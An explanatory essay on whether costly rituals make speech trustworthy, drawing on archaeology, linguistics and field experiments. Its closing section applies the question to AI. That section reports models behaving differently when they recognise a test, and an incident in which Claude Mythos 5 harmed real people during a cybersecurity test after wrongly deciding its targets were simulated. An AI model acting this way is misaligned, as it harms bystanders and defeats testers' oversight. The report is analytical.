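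The distance and the quantities are good evidence against practical use as a general explanation. The preference for red is weaker evidence than it looks, because redder ochre usually contains more haematite. People who wanted haematite for some practical purpose would have ended up with redder pieces even if they didn't care about colour. *How people used ochre at Rose Cottage Cave, South Africa* avoids the word "pigment" because the word assumes a particular use.

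People may well have used the same lump of ochre for several purposes. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* reports that some researchers think traditional societies rarely separate practical from symbolic uses, so any material used regularly for generations would soon have acquired a meaning. This is reasonable, but it would make ochre a poor guide to when ritual began, since the practical use could have begun thousands of years earlier.

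Even if people used ochre mostly to paint themselves, body painting is not always part of a ritual. Watts (2018), in *Ochre and Human Evolution*, observes that people in recorded societies use red body paint most widely in collective rituals, but calls it a fundamental challenge to better support the inference from these societies to the distant past. Dapschauskas and colleagues likewise say that their interpretation comes from primatology, psychology and anthropology, not from the counts. They discuss the coalition model alongside an "ecological stress" hypothesis, in which groups under growing pressure relied more on ritual to hold together. Habitual ochre use from 160,000 years ago fits both, so the date does not show that mothers were responsible.

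### Red in warm times, black in cold

Neanderthals allow a sharper test, because Power and colleagues predict that Neanderthal use of ochre varied with the climate, and few other theories of ochre do. They reason that glacial winters left women so short of food that they could conceive in only one season. A man who deserted his partner would then have found few other women able to conceive, so women did not need red paint and had some reason to hide menstruation. In warmer periods the fertile season would have lengthened, men would again have gained by seeking other partners, and women would have needed red paint.

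Some of the European evidence fits. Several sites have ochre from a warm period shortly before 190,000 years ago. Power and colleagues found only one probable piece from the long glacial period that followed, which lasted until about 130,000 years ago. At two French sites with long sequences, Combe Grenal and Pech de l'Azé IV, later Neanderthals used red ochre mostly in milder periods and black manganese mostly in colder ones.

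But the model also predicts red pigment in the warm period between 128,000 and 116,000 years ago, and Power and colleagues knew of none. They suggest this is because too few sites survive, since archaeologists had found only seven occupied shelters of that age in Europe, and they accept that further digging could prove them wrong. They also find it hard to explain the preference for black in the cold. They suggest that Neanderthals avoided red because it recalled menstruation, but they proposed this only after seeing the evidence.

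### When did people begin to talk?

A ritual that made speech possible has to be older than speech. Speech leaves no remains, and estimates of its age differ by hundreds of thousands of years.

Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that something close to modern language existed about half a million years ago, in the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals. Their genetic evidence includes interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans, and two changes, shared by both groups but absent in other apes, in the protein that the gene *FOXP2* encodes. Damage to this gene causes speech disorders. Dediu and Levinson conclude that Neanderthals had speech, a vocabulary and some system for combining words. They describe the evidence as circumstantial, and a shared gene shows at most that Neanderthals had one requirement for speech.

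Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use evidence from living people to estimate the minimum age of the capacity for language. Every human population has language, and all languages have much in common. If the capacity had evolved after populations began to separate, some population should lack it or have something very different. The earliest separation that geneticists can detect divided the ancestors of the Khoisan from those of everyone else. Using 15 genetic studies, they put this split at about 135,000 years ago, so the capacity must be at least that old.

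The date of the split is imprecise. The upper estimates in the 15 studies range from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the lower ones from 53,000 to 178,000. *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages* gives a range of 160,000 to 300,000. An earlier split would strengthen the argument for early language, because the capacity for language would have to be older than the split.

Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the spread of symbolic behaviour about 100,000 years ago, which reverses the order that Knight and Rappaport proposed. But Dapschauskas and colleagues find that ochre use was already habitual about 160,000 years ago. If ochre was part of ritual, then ritual began before the spread that language supposedly triggered. Ritual may still have come after language, since 135,000 years ago is only the latest date at which the capacity for language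 could have appeared.

The argument from universals cannot settle whether speech or ritual came first, because it works equally well for both. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* applies it to music and dancing in time, which are also found among all known peoples, and reaches the same date. One could make the same argument for marriage or promises.

It also applies only to what people inherit biologically. People on every continent use mobile phones, but that doesn't show that their common ancestors had them. On Knight's theory, people before ritual lacked a society in which words were worth believing even though they take little effort to say, and one group can learn such an arrangement from another. He could therefore accept that the capacity for language is very old and claim that people began to make full use of it later. That would let him keep his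 date of about 130,000 years ago, but he would have to explain why the capacity evolved if people were not yet using it.

### Which findings would refute which scenario

No single date would refute all the scenarios, but certain combinations of findings would be fatal to particular claims.

| If researchers established that… | …they would refute |
| --- | --- |
| people had full language 500,000 years ago, and no regular collective ritual until long afterwards | the claim that ritual made speech possible |
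| early pigment users had no preference for red, or used it mainly for practical work | the coalition model's explanation of ochre |
| couples lived on shared meat for a million years before anyone used symbols | Deacon's claim that such couples needed a symbolic contract |
| male baboons' greetings do not affect whom they later support | Watanabe and Smuts's claim that greetings help secure cooperation |

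The combination in the top row threatens Knight's account most. If Dediu and Levinson are right, people were talking some 340,000 years before ochre use became habitual. Power and colleagues could answer that the earliest coalitions used blood and plant juices, which have rotted away. This would not be merely an excuse, because they predicted that early displays would be occasional and would rely heavily on perishable materials. But the ochre is weaker evidence for the account the more those displays relied on perishable paint.

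Evidence of early language would be less of a problem for Deacon's account, because he put the first symbols well before 500,000 years ago. But hardly any evidence could confirm his account. A butchered bone can show that someone ate meat, but not that a hunter had promised it to his wife. Watanabe and Smuts can test their claim most easily, since they can watch living animals, but no result from baboons could show when humans began to trust words.

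### Several capacities instead of one

All this assumes that language had a beginning and that ritual could have come before it. In *What enables human language?*, a review in *Science*, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) argue that language combines several capacities, each with its own history, and that no single factor produced it. They think some of these capacities developed over hundreds of thousands or even millions of years. Culture and biology also affected each other. For example, as communication became more complex, people who could learn complex signals had an advantage.

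One of these capacities is vocal learning, the ability to learn new sounds by listening. Apes and monkeys have very little of this ability, but some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants have it. A young zebra finch learns his song from adult males, and he learns it badly if researchers reduce the activity of his version of *FOXP2* in part of his brain. Vocal learning has evolved several times without words, oaths or initiations, so a theory of ritual does not need to explain it.

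Arnon and colleagues also point to the strong human urge to share information, which they say is rare in other animals. This is closer to the problem that concerned Knight and Rappaport, but the urge would make people talk without giving listeners a reason to believe them. An account of trust could therefore be added to the several histories that Arnon and colleagues describe, though kinship, reputation and punishment are alternatives to ritual as explanations.

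Arnon and colleagues draw on recent sign languages to explain grammatical structure by the way people use a language with one another and pass it on to new learners. Knight's claim that metaphor, grammar and talk about absent things all emerged together fits badly with this view. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had no common language began meeting at new schools in the late 1970s. They pooled the gestures they had used at home, and younger children turned these into a language with its own grammar, without anyone having to go through an ordeal first. Knight could again reply that the children had grown up among people who already trusted one another.

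## Whether costly rituals build trust in living communities

Nobody can observe the first rituals, but researchers can study how people treat one another in communities where they still walk on hot coals, drag carts by hooks in their skin or give up meat for their gods. Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Religious signaling and prosociality* and found that people often regard those who practise a religion as more trustworthy, especially within the same religion. Results conflict on whether practising people really are more trustworthy.

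### Revealing, bonding and teaching

Suppose 20 villagers at a festival drag carts by hooks in their backs, while 80 others only sing. Afterwards, each of the 20 gives the temple 120 rupees, and each of the 80 gives 60. The difference has at least three possible explanations.

On the signalling explanation, the 20 people were already more committed to the temple and would have given 120 rupees the week before. The hooks showed their neighbours this commitment but did not change it.

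If the bonding explanation is right, they would have given only 60 the week before. Durkheim argued in 1912 that when people gather to sing and dance, excitement spreads through the crowd until each person feels part of something greater. He called this collective effervescence. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse emphasizes suffering more. He argues that rare and painful rituals leave vivid memories, and that people come to identify closely with others who went through the same thing.

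The learning explanation concerns the onlookers. The American anthropologist Joseph Henrich pointed out in 2009 that people who learn from others risk adopting beliefs that their teachers only pretend to hold. Learners should therefore pay attention to what Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be foolish for anyone who did not hold the belief. A man who says a blue mushroom is safe to eat may be lying, but he is more convincing if he eats one. A girl who sees her uncle walk over hot coals for a goddess has good reason to think he believes in the goddess, and may come to believe in her too.

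This explanation comes closest of the three to accounting for trust in words, because the display makes a statement more credible. But it applies only to statements that the action depends on, such as the uncle's claim to believe in the goddess.

| Explanation | Performers before the ritual | Effect on performers | Effect on onlookers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signalling | Already more committed | None needed | They learn whom to trust |
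| Bonding | Much like other people | They become more committed | They change if they share the excitement |
| Learning | Sincere believers | None needed | They take up the performers' beliefs |

Choosing participants at random would separate signalling from bonding, because those chosen would on average be no more committed beforehand than the rest. Researchers can't reasonably assign people to have hooks put in their backs, so most studies compare people who chose different rituals.

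### Communes that lasted

Free-riders can ruin a commune, so how long a commune lasts is a rough test of whether its members can rely on one another. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes and counted the costly requirements each imposed, such as giving up meat or personal possessions. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer than those with fewer, but the same was not true of secular communes.

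Rappaport's theory could explain the difference. A secular commune's rules have no sanctity, so its members can always decide that giving up meat isn't worth the trouble. The pattern among the religious communes might also arise because communes that lasted for decades had more time to make rules, and left more records of them, than communes that collapsed within a year or two. But then the secular communes should show the same pattern.

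More recent communes provide less support. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. However, this difference was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers controlled for each commune's size, age and land ownership. Neither joining fees nor income sharing had a clear effect on survival.

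These results are weaker evidence against costly entry than they seem. Because of missing data, the full analysis covered only 233 communes. If 19 per cent of them failed, as in the whole sample, the analysis relied on about 44 failures. Its estimate implies that a joining fee doubled a commune's odds of surviving, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. A joining fee is also not a ritual, and Bader and colleagues looked at fees and religion separately, although Sosis and Bressler had found that requirements helped only religious communes.

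Neither study measured trust directly. A commune may last because its members believe one another, but it may also last because they work hard or own good land.

### A hundred shekels

Games with real money come closer to measuring how people treat one another. Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle ran one in religious and secular kibbutzim, Israeli communities that traditionally share their property. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz could each claim part of a pool of 100 shekels. If their claims came to more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise each received what he had claimed, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them. Two players who claimed 50 each took home 50 each, while two who claimed nothing took home 75 each. But a player got back only 0.75 of each shekel he left in the pool, so he was better off claiming it as long as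 the total stayed within 100.

Religious men who went to synagogue more often claimed less, mainly because men who went every day claimed the least. Attendance made no difference among religious women, so living in a religious community does not seem to be enough by itself to reduce claims. Ruffle and Sosis (2007), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, leave open whether communal prayer makes men more cooperative or cooperative men pray more.

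The effect was small. The correlation between men's attendance and their claims was −0.18, so attendance accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in claims. Bulbulia and Mahoney ran a game with Christians in New Zealand and found a correlation of 0.19 between hours of religious practice and generosity to other Christians. This correlation is almost the same size, but it was not statistically significant, so it counts as a failure to find an effect. In small samples, an effect this weak will often be indistinguishable from chance.

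The anthropologist Montserrat Soler found somewhat stronger effects among followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion. She asked 253 of them how closely they followed 11 practices, such as fasting, avoiding forbidden foods and dressing in white on Fridays. More observant followers reported doing more to help other members of their congregation (a standardised effect of 0.31) and contributed more in a game with fellow members (0.22). The game is better evidence, because people who exaggerate their piety in a questionnaire may also exaggerate their helpfulness.

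Martin Lang and his colleagues tested whether a cost alone, without religion, could separate cooperators from free-riders. In their experiment with Czech students, which Northover and colleagues describe, they first used a game to identify which students cooperated and which were free-riders. Each student then chose between two groups for further rounds. One was free, and the other took 15 per cent of each player's money before every round and gave nothing in return. Of the cooperators, 57 per cent chose the group with the charge, compared with 32 per cent of the free-riders.

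This is clear evidence of sorting, since the students chose before anything in the new group could change them. But a charge that sorts people this imperfectly helps most where honest people are already common. Suppose it separated honest people from liars as well as it sorted these students. Honest people would then make up 81 per cent of the costly group if the population was 70 per cent honest, but only 43 per cent if it was 30 per cent honest. The listener in the earlier example needed 80 per cent of reports to be true, so the first group would be just honest enough.

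Long-running surveys offer another way to deal with self-selection, because researchers can imitate an experiment by comparing people who attend services more with otherwise similar people who attend less. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) reports such an analysis, which estimated that much more frequent attendance would slightly increase forgiveness and people's sense of meaning and purpose, but would not clearly change their sense of belonging or how supported they felt by others. If attending services bonds people, belonging and support should both have risen, though ordinary services may be too calm to produce the excitement Durkheim had in mind.

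### Hooks and coins in Mauritius

The best-known field study took place at Thaipusam, a Hindu festival in Mauritius. Some worshippers only sing and pray together, while others perform the kavadi. These performers pierce themselves with needles and skewers, carry heavy bamboo structures and drag carts by hooks in their skin for more than four hours, then climb barefoot to the temple of the god Murugan.

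In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and his colleagues paid worshippers ten 20-rupee coins to fill in a survey, then let them give some of the money away anonymously. The 200 rupees were about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, according to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*. Aarhus University, where several of the researchers worked, reported 86 participants. Those who had performed the kavadi gave more than twice as much as those who had only sung and prayed, and people who reported more pain gave more.

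People who had walked beside the performers without being pierced also gave more. Bonding or learning could explain this, since these observers had not gone through the ordeal that day, but so could signalling. Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) notes that many of them were relatives of the performers and had performed the kavadi themselves in earlier years, so they may have been just as committed. The money went to the temple, so the donations may reflect devotion to Murugan more than generosity to neighbours.

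Pain is also an imperfect measure of what performers give up. LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory for research on religion, summarises later research in Mauritius in which people of low status mostly took more piercings, while people of high status carried larger and more expensive altars. A rich performer may therefore give up more than a poor one while suffering less pain.

Some evidence for bonding comes from a fire-walking ceremony in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique. Xygalatas and his colleagues fitted walkers and spectators with heart-rate monitors. The heart rates of the walkers and of their relatives and friends rose and fell almost together, even though people walked one at a time. Visitors' heart rates did not follow the same pattern. This shows that people can share excitement without moving in time with one another. It does not show that the excitement brought them closer, because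 relatives already cared about the walkers, and that alone might have produced the result.

Laboratory experiments can vary the pain while keeping the people the same. *The Martyrdom Effect* describes five experiments on giving to charities and shared funds. In one, players put more money into a common fund when they expected contributing to hurt. They did not expect the others to give more, and nobody else could see what they gave, so they were not advertising their loyalty. The prospect of suffering for a cause can therefore raise contributions without sorting. However, the players gave before they had suffered and did not go through an ordeal together, so Durkheim's crowds and Whitehouse's shared memories cannot explain the result.

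### Why people take the hooks

The signalling explanation needs a reason why disloyal people do not go through the ritual as well, since a piercing, for example, is physically no harder for them than for believers. Sosis suggested that committed members find a ritual easier than outsiders expect it to be, because they have known it since childhood.

Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, tested this with 369 people. Some were Tamil Hindus, whose community performs the kavadi, and the others were Christians, who rarely take part. The researchers showed each person a photograph of someone either performing the kavadi or hiking with a heavy backpack, and asked what it would be like to do the same.

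Sosis was right about pain. An estimated 77 per cent of the Tamils would say that the kavadi would hurt little or not at all, compared with 41 per cent of the Christians. But the Tamils thought it would be more expensive, with an estimated 76 per cent putting the cost of preparing above 4,000 rupees, compared with 54 per cent of the Christians. Even the Tamils' answers about pain may reflect etiquette, because they regard showing pain during the kavadi as a sign of insincerity.

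The groups differed most clearly in the benefits they expected. Tamils listed more benefits and were more confident that the ritual would help with illness, money troubles and evil spirits. As in the earlier example of the ordeal, the two groups may differ in what they gain rather than in what they endure. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues propose that believers expect help from both the god and their neighbours, while a free-rider expects it only from his neighbours and doesn't think that is worth being pierced with hooks.

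This could explain why costly requirements helped only religious communes. It also changes what neighbours can learn from the hooks, since someone who is pierced with them hoping for a cure shows faith in Murugan and perhaps desperation. Earlier research found that people who performed the kavadi more intensely were more likely to report a chronic illness. Neighbours still need another reason to think a sick and devout man will share his food or tell them the truth.

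The Tamils most often said that taking part was only "a little bit likely" to make people trust them more. Their most common view of more intense performances was that they would not make the benefits more likely. A signal can work even if performers don't know how it works, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that more suffering earns more trust.

### Reputations in two Tamil villages

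The anthropologist Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two villages in southern India, where Hindus and Christians live together, to find out what neighbours conclude from a ritual. Her team asked 782 adults, 97 per cent of those in the villages, to name villagers with particular good qualities. She then compared the names with records of who worshipped every week and who took part in public acts such as fire-walking.

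People who worshipped at a church or temple at least once a week had 1.8 times the odds of being nominated as generous. Those who performed more public acts, or costlier ones, also received more nominations. But being possessed by a deity, one of the most dramatic things a Hindu villager can do, had no reliable effect on nominations.

Fire-walking puts a person's reputation at greater risk than their feet. If a worshipper falls on the coals, or throws down a coconut that doesn't break, villagers take it as a sign that the goddess Mariyamman has rejected the offering because of some wrongdoing. Gossip may then damage the whole family. So a woman with something to hide and some fear of the goddess has good reason not to take part, even if she could bear the heat. This makes fire-walking more like a medieval ordeal, where the guilty feared that God would expose them, than like a peacock's tail,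 which weak birds struggle to grow.

Power's results suggest that a reputation for kindness builds up slowly. *Discerning devotion* (2016) reports that people who invested more in religious life over the long term had a reputation for devotion and for several qualities that benefit others. After a single festival, those who had performed costlier acts gained a slightly better reputation for physical strength and hard work, the qualities that an act like fire-walking shows most directly.

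In a further paper, whose abstract MindBlog's *Religiosity and social support* (2017) reprints, Power also found that villagers who worshipped regularly and performed costlier acts were more likely to support others and could call on more support themselves. *Religious parents receive more alloparental aid in rural Bangladesh*, a field study from December 2025, reported that religious parents got more help with childcare from their religious networks, though men and women earned this help through different practices.

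These studies cannot easily separate the effect of ritual from that of existing ties. A generous woman with many friends may go to the temple because her friends go. In a study of Indonesia's financial crisis of the late 1990s, Daniel Chen found that the families who lost the most also increased their attendance at Qur'an study groups the most. Families who increased their attendance were 49 per cent less likely to need credit or charity to buy food four months later, compared with a 23 per cent reduction for families whose attendance stayed the same. Attendance may have earned them help, but during the crisis it was a sign of need as well as commitment.

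A person's standing also affects how much credit a display brings. Dumas, Barker and Power note in *When does reputation lie?* that prominent people in southern India gain more from public acts of devotion than others do. If the headman's wife gets more credit than another woman for walking over the same coals, their neighbours are judging something besides the walk.

### Small offerings and extra sacrifices

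Purzycki and Arakchaa (2013) ruled out the influence of friendship and family ties by asking people in the Tyva Republic, in Russian Siberia, about fictional characters. Tyvans leave food, tobacco or money for local spirits at piles of stones and branches, and they put more trust in a character who always left offerings than in those who did not. The effect was modest (a correlation of 0.24). Like the findings on weekly worship, this fits Rappaport better than Knight, because a small customary act was enough to raise trust.

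A study on the Indonesian island of Siberut fits Knight's account better. Singh and Henrich told 68 Mentawai villagers about two fictional shamans who both kept every taboo of their profession. One also gave up things that no taboo prohibited. The villagers had an estimated 88 per cent chance of picking him as the more generous and trustworthy. Accepting the rules cannot explain this preference, because both men followed them, but the extra sacrifice probably can.

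### Other people's gods

If ritual creates trust only among people who share the same fictions, as Knight's theory suggests, then a Muslim's fasting should mean little to a Christian. Hall and colleagues (2015) tested this in four experiments. In two, Christian students rated an imaginary man as more trustworthy if he gave a tenth of his income to a charity of his own religion, whether he was Christian or Muslim. In another, a Catholic or Muslim man attended a business dinner that served only food his religion forbade. Students trusted him more if he went hungry than if he ate. They also trusted him more than if they did not know what he had done, which shows that they were not merely punishing a hypocrite.

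A similar experiment suggests that the religion itself may not matter. Northover and Adam Cohen described a vegetarian Hindu to Americans who were not Hindus. They trusted him more when he refused meat than when he ate it, whether his reasons for being vegetarian were religious or secular. Perhaps people trust anyone who sticks to a principle despite some inconvenience, whether or not that person belongs to a religious community.

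Outside America, trust has sometimes not extended beyond the group. Students in Illinois, most of them Christian, thought better of a woman in a photograph if she was wearing a nun's habit, but Muslim students in Malaysia did not. In Mauritius, John Shaver and his colleagues let Christians and Hindus divide money among ten men in photographs. A man of the participant's own ancestry had about four times the odds of receiving something if he wore a badge of the participant's religion, such as a cross or a smear of ash, but the same badge hardly helped a man of different ancestry.

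The kavadi study suggests the opposite, since people who had performed the painful ritual were more likely to describe themselves as Mauritian rather than Hindu. Northover and colleagues think that everyday observance may encourage people to favour their own group, while rare and costly public rituals may widen their loyalties. But Hindus are the largest religious group in Mauritius, so a Hindu there may feel little conflict between the two identities. The same effect would be more surprising in a country where Hindus were a small and unpopular minority.

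### Do people who perform rituals lie less?

Most of these studies measured generosity or general trust, but a generous person may still exaggerate. *Reputational Poverty Traps* lists the eight qualities Power asked villagers about, which include generosity, good character and giving good advice, but not truthfulness.

Very few studies measure honesty directly, and most of those use games in which people can cheat in private. In one, players roll a two-coloured die to decide who gets some money, after secretly choosing which colour gives it to them and which gives it to someone else. Nobody can prove that a player switched the colours after seeing the die, but over many rolls honest players should give themselves about half the money, so researchers can tell how much a group cheats.

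Xygalatas and his colleagues played 30 rounds of this game with Hindus in Mauritius, who could allocate the money to themselves or to a Hindu in a distant village. People cheated slightly less if they had performed the kavadi more often. How often they prayed or went on an annual pilgrimage made no difference. On Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, Quentin Atkinson found nearly the reverse. People who prayed more often cheated less, but those who went to church more often did not. Private prayer cannot signal anything to other people, so the result from Tanna favours sincere belief over public display.

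Other experiments suggest that ritual influences honesty more when something brings it to mind. *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* describes a test in which people could claim money they had not earned while listening to religious music, secular music, noise or nothing. With religious music playing, false claims fell by about 4 percentage points for each step up a seven-point scale of ritual attendance. With secular music, they fell by less than 1 point, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. In an earlier study, *Music As a Sacred Cue?*, religious music did not reduce cheating overall, but the more religious participants cheated less while it was playing. If ritual works this way, it may keep people honest near the temple but have much less effect on everyday speech, such as a report of bison.

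*The Effects of Extreme Rituals on Moral Behavior* (Mitkidis, Ayal and colleagues, 2017) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. Participants at an extreme religious ritual reported the roll of a die and could lie about it. Watching the ritual made people more honest, but performing it did not. This counts against the idea that pain makes people truthful by bonding them to the group. The signalling explanation is consistent with the result, provided that the performers were unusually honest to begin with and had little room to improve. The learning explanation fits best, because it predicts a change in the onlookers. But they became more honest within hours, and learning to share a faith probably takes longer. They may have felt ashamed to cheat after watching someone else suffer.

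### Do listeners believe them more?

Even if initiated people were more truthful, their honesty would help to start a language only if others knew about it and listened. In a related study, Blais and colleagues (2018) told Christian participants that a partner in another room would toss a coin 100 times and report each result, truthfully or not. Participants guessed whether each report was true, and would win money if they were right 80 per cent of the time. The partner's profile said either that he almost always volunteered for religious causes or that he never did. In fact, the partner was a computer that told the truth in 66 per cent of rounds.

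In the first round, when participants had only the profile to judge by, 45 believed the practising partner and 43 believed the non-practising one, a difference well within chance. After that, they watched what the partner did and came to believe about 66 per cent of his reports, whether or not he practised his religion and whether he was Christian or Muslim. Brain recordings suggested that people approached the decision differently with a practising partner, but they did not believe him more often.

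This result is weaker evidence against the ritual account than it looks. The profile was itself easy to fake, since anyone can write that he volunteers, and reading about a stranger's good works is very different from watching a neighbour walk over hot coals. But the result agrees with the objection that people who can check a speaker's record have little need for his religious credentials.

A fairer test would take place in a community where all the boys of a certain age go through an initiation together. Researchers could show a bag of seeds to some newly initiated boys and to others who were a few months too young, without letting anyone else see inside. Each boy would report how many seeds the bag held and earn more for a higher number. His neighbours would decide whether to bet on his report, and someone would then count the seeds to check it. Because birthdays would decide who had been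 initiated, more committed boys could not select themselves into the initiation.

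## What could do the work of ritual for an AI speaker

Researchers could give the seed-counting task to an AI with a camera, but they couldn't initiate it first, because it has no skin to scar and no age group to join. Its listeners would still have to decide whether to believe it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. A false sentence is no harder for them to produce than a true one, and they often report on things their users haven't seen, such as the contents of a thousand documents.

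Rappaport and Knight wanted to explain trust between humans, so applying their theories to machines is an extrapolation. Researchers have studied cost, inner states, obligation and exclusion in AI separately and mostly for reasons unrelated to ritual.

*AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) lists four things that let people trust one another: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies that limit what people can do. Morals and reputation work from person to person, while laws and technologies work better among strangers. Ritual, as Rappaport and Knight describe it, works mainly through morals and reputation. If listeners can't rely on either in an AI, their trust will have to depend more on laws and technologies.

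### Applications that anyone can write

AI has already weakened one costly signal between humans. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with written proposals. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and the site's click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it.

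Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and they were also more likely to complete the job successfully. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, so a signal can work even if it takes very little effort, provided that it takes more effort for less able workers.

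By 2024 the same increase in the score was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The real effect may be smaller, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailored proposals.

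Under the signalling condition, faking a signal must not benefit those who lack the quality it indicates. A good proposal fails this condition once everyone can produce one in seconds. An AI that speaks for itself has this problem from the start, because a careful tone and relevant detail are no evidence that it took care.

### Robots that give sermons

An AI could back up a claim by using an expensive amount of computing power, but its maker or user would pay for it. Listeners may also doubt that an AI can make a sacrifice at all. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) starts from Henrich's idea that people learn from those whose actions would be foolish if they didn't hold their stated beliefs. A priest's celibacy is one such action, but a robot gives nothing up by being celibate if it cannot feel deprived.

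Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, gives a 25-minute sermon. Human preachers spoke in the building next door. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left either building, not counting 24 who had come specially to see the robot. Each visitor received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could give any part of it to the temple. Overall, 31 per cent gave everything and 25 per cent gave nothing. Those who had heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and showed less commitment in their donations.

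The human sermons had different words and no special effects, so this study alone can't show that the robot was responsible. In a second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human. The robot again had lower credibility, and its listeners showed less commitment, measured partly by how willing they were to pass on the message. In a third study, online, people read a sermon described as the work of either a preacher or an AI program. The study found that people gave the AI less credit partly because they thought it had less of a mind.

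The random assignment makes this good evidence that people discount a religious speaker who seems unable to believe or suffer. It is weaker evidence about ordinary statements, since a visitor who donates less after a robot's sermon may still believe the robot about when the temple closes. Religious habits are also changing. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes people who confess moral failings to chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities. But when a Catholic website launched an AI "priest", a public backlash led it to remove the title within two days. Some people may take advice from a machine but not accept it as a priest.

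Signalling theory does not require signallers to suffer. The males in Grafen's model don't need feelings, because natural selection removes those that advertise too much. Training could do something similar for an AI if it reliably made models that produce falsehoods less likely to do so again. Listeners would then have a reason to believe the AI even if it couldn't feel anything. But they would need to know that the training had worked, and they can't learn this from the AI's statements.

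### Looking inside

Researchers can record what happens inside a language model while it produces a sentence, in far more detail than they can with a human brain. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites work that found patterns of internal activity underlying traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. A recording of this activity is an index in Peirce's sense because the activity causes it.

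But the recording shows only that a pattern occurred, and researchers must infer from other cases that the pattern goes with dishonesty. If a company trained a model until the recordings looked right, it might change the pattern without changing the behaviour. The recordings would then be poor evidence of honesty, just as a deep roar is poor evidence of fighting ability if a stag has grown a longer neck without becoming a better fighter.

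Observing behaviour is the obvious alternative, but models can sometimes recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will misbehave in 2 per cent of tests. If it treats every conversation with users as real, it will misbehave in 20 per cent of those conversations, ten times the rate seen in testing.

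An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved a different mistake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, though AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

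A model's answers about right and wrong can therefore be poor evidence of how it will act. So can a person's, but people who break rules they know usually have something to gain, which gives others some idea of when to be careful. It is harder to know when a model will act against its answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This matches the earlier rule that an excuse must be as public as the performance, since a private belief that nothing is real is not a valid excuse.

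Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Behaviour alone can't settle this if both explanations predict the same good results. Recordings of a model's internal activity might, but only if researchers can first establish which activity shows that the model has detected a test.

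### Promises from something nobody can punish

Rappaport's theory seems to suit AI better than Knight's in one respect, because it doesn't require sincerity. It wouldn't matter if a chatbot that said "I promise" had no intentions. But others would still have to recognise the chatbot as able to make promises, and they would need some reason to expect it to keep them.

The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that AI lacks something even more basic, the ability to assert, or state that something is so. They set two conditions for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They include the second condition because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms.

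On their account, a language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first condition. Developers usually train such a model further, for example to give correct answers or keep to its sources. After this training, the model may meet the first condition, but it still fails the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts accounts that define assertion by its norms with descriptive ones, which might define it as the expression of a belief. On a descriptive account of that kind, sanctions would be irrelevant, and the question would be whether the model has beliefs. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position by calling chatbots "proto-assertors". The label matters little to a listener who wants to know what will happen if a chatbot's report is false.

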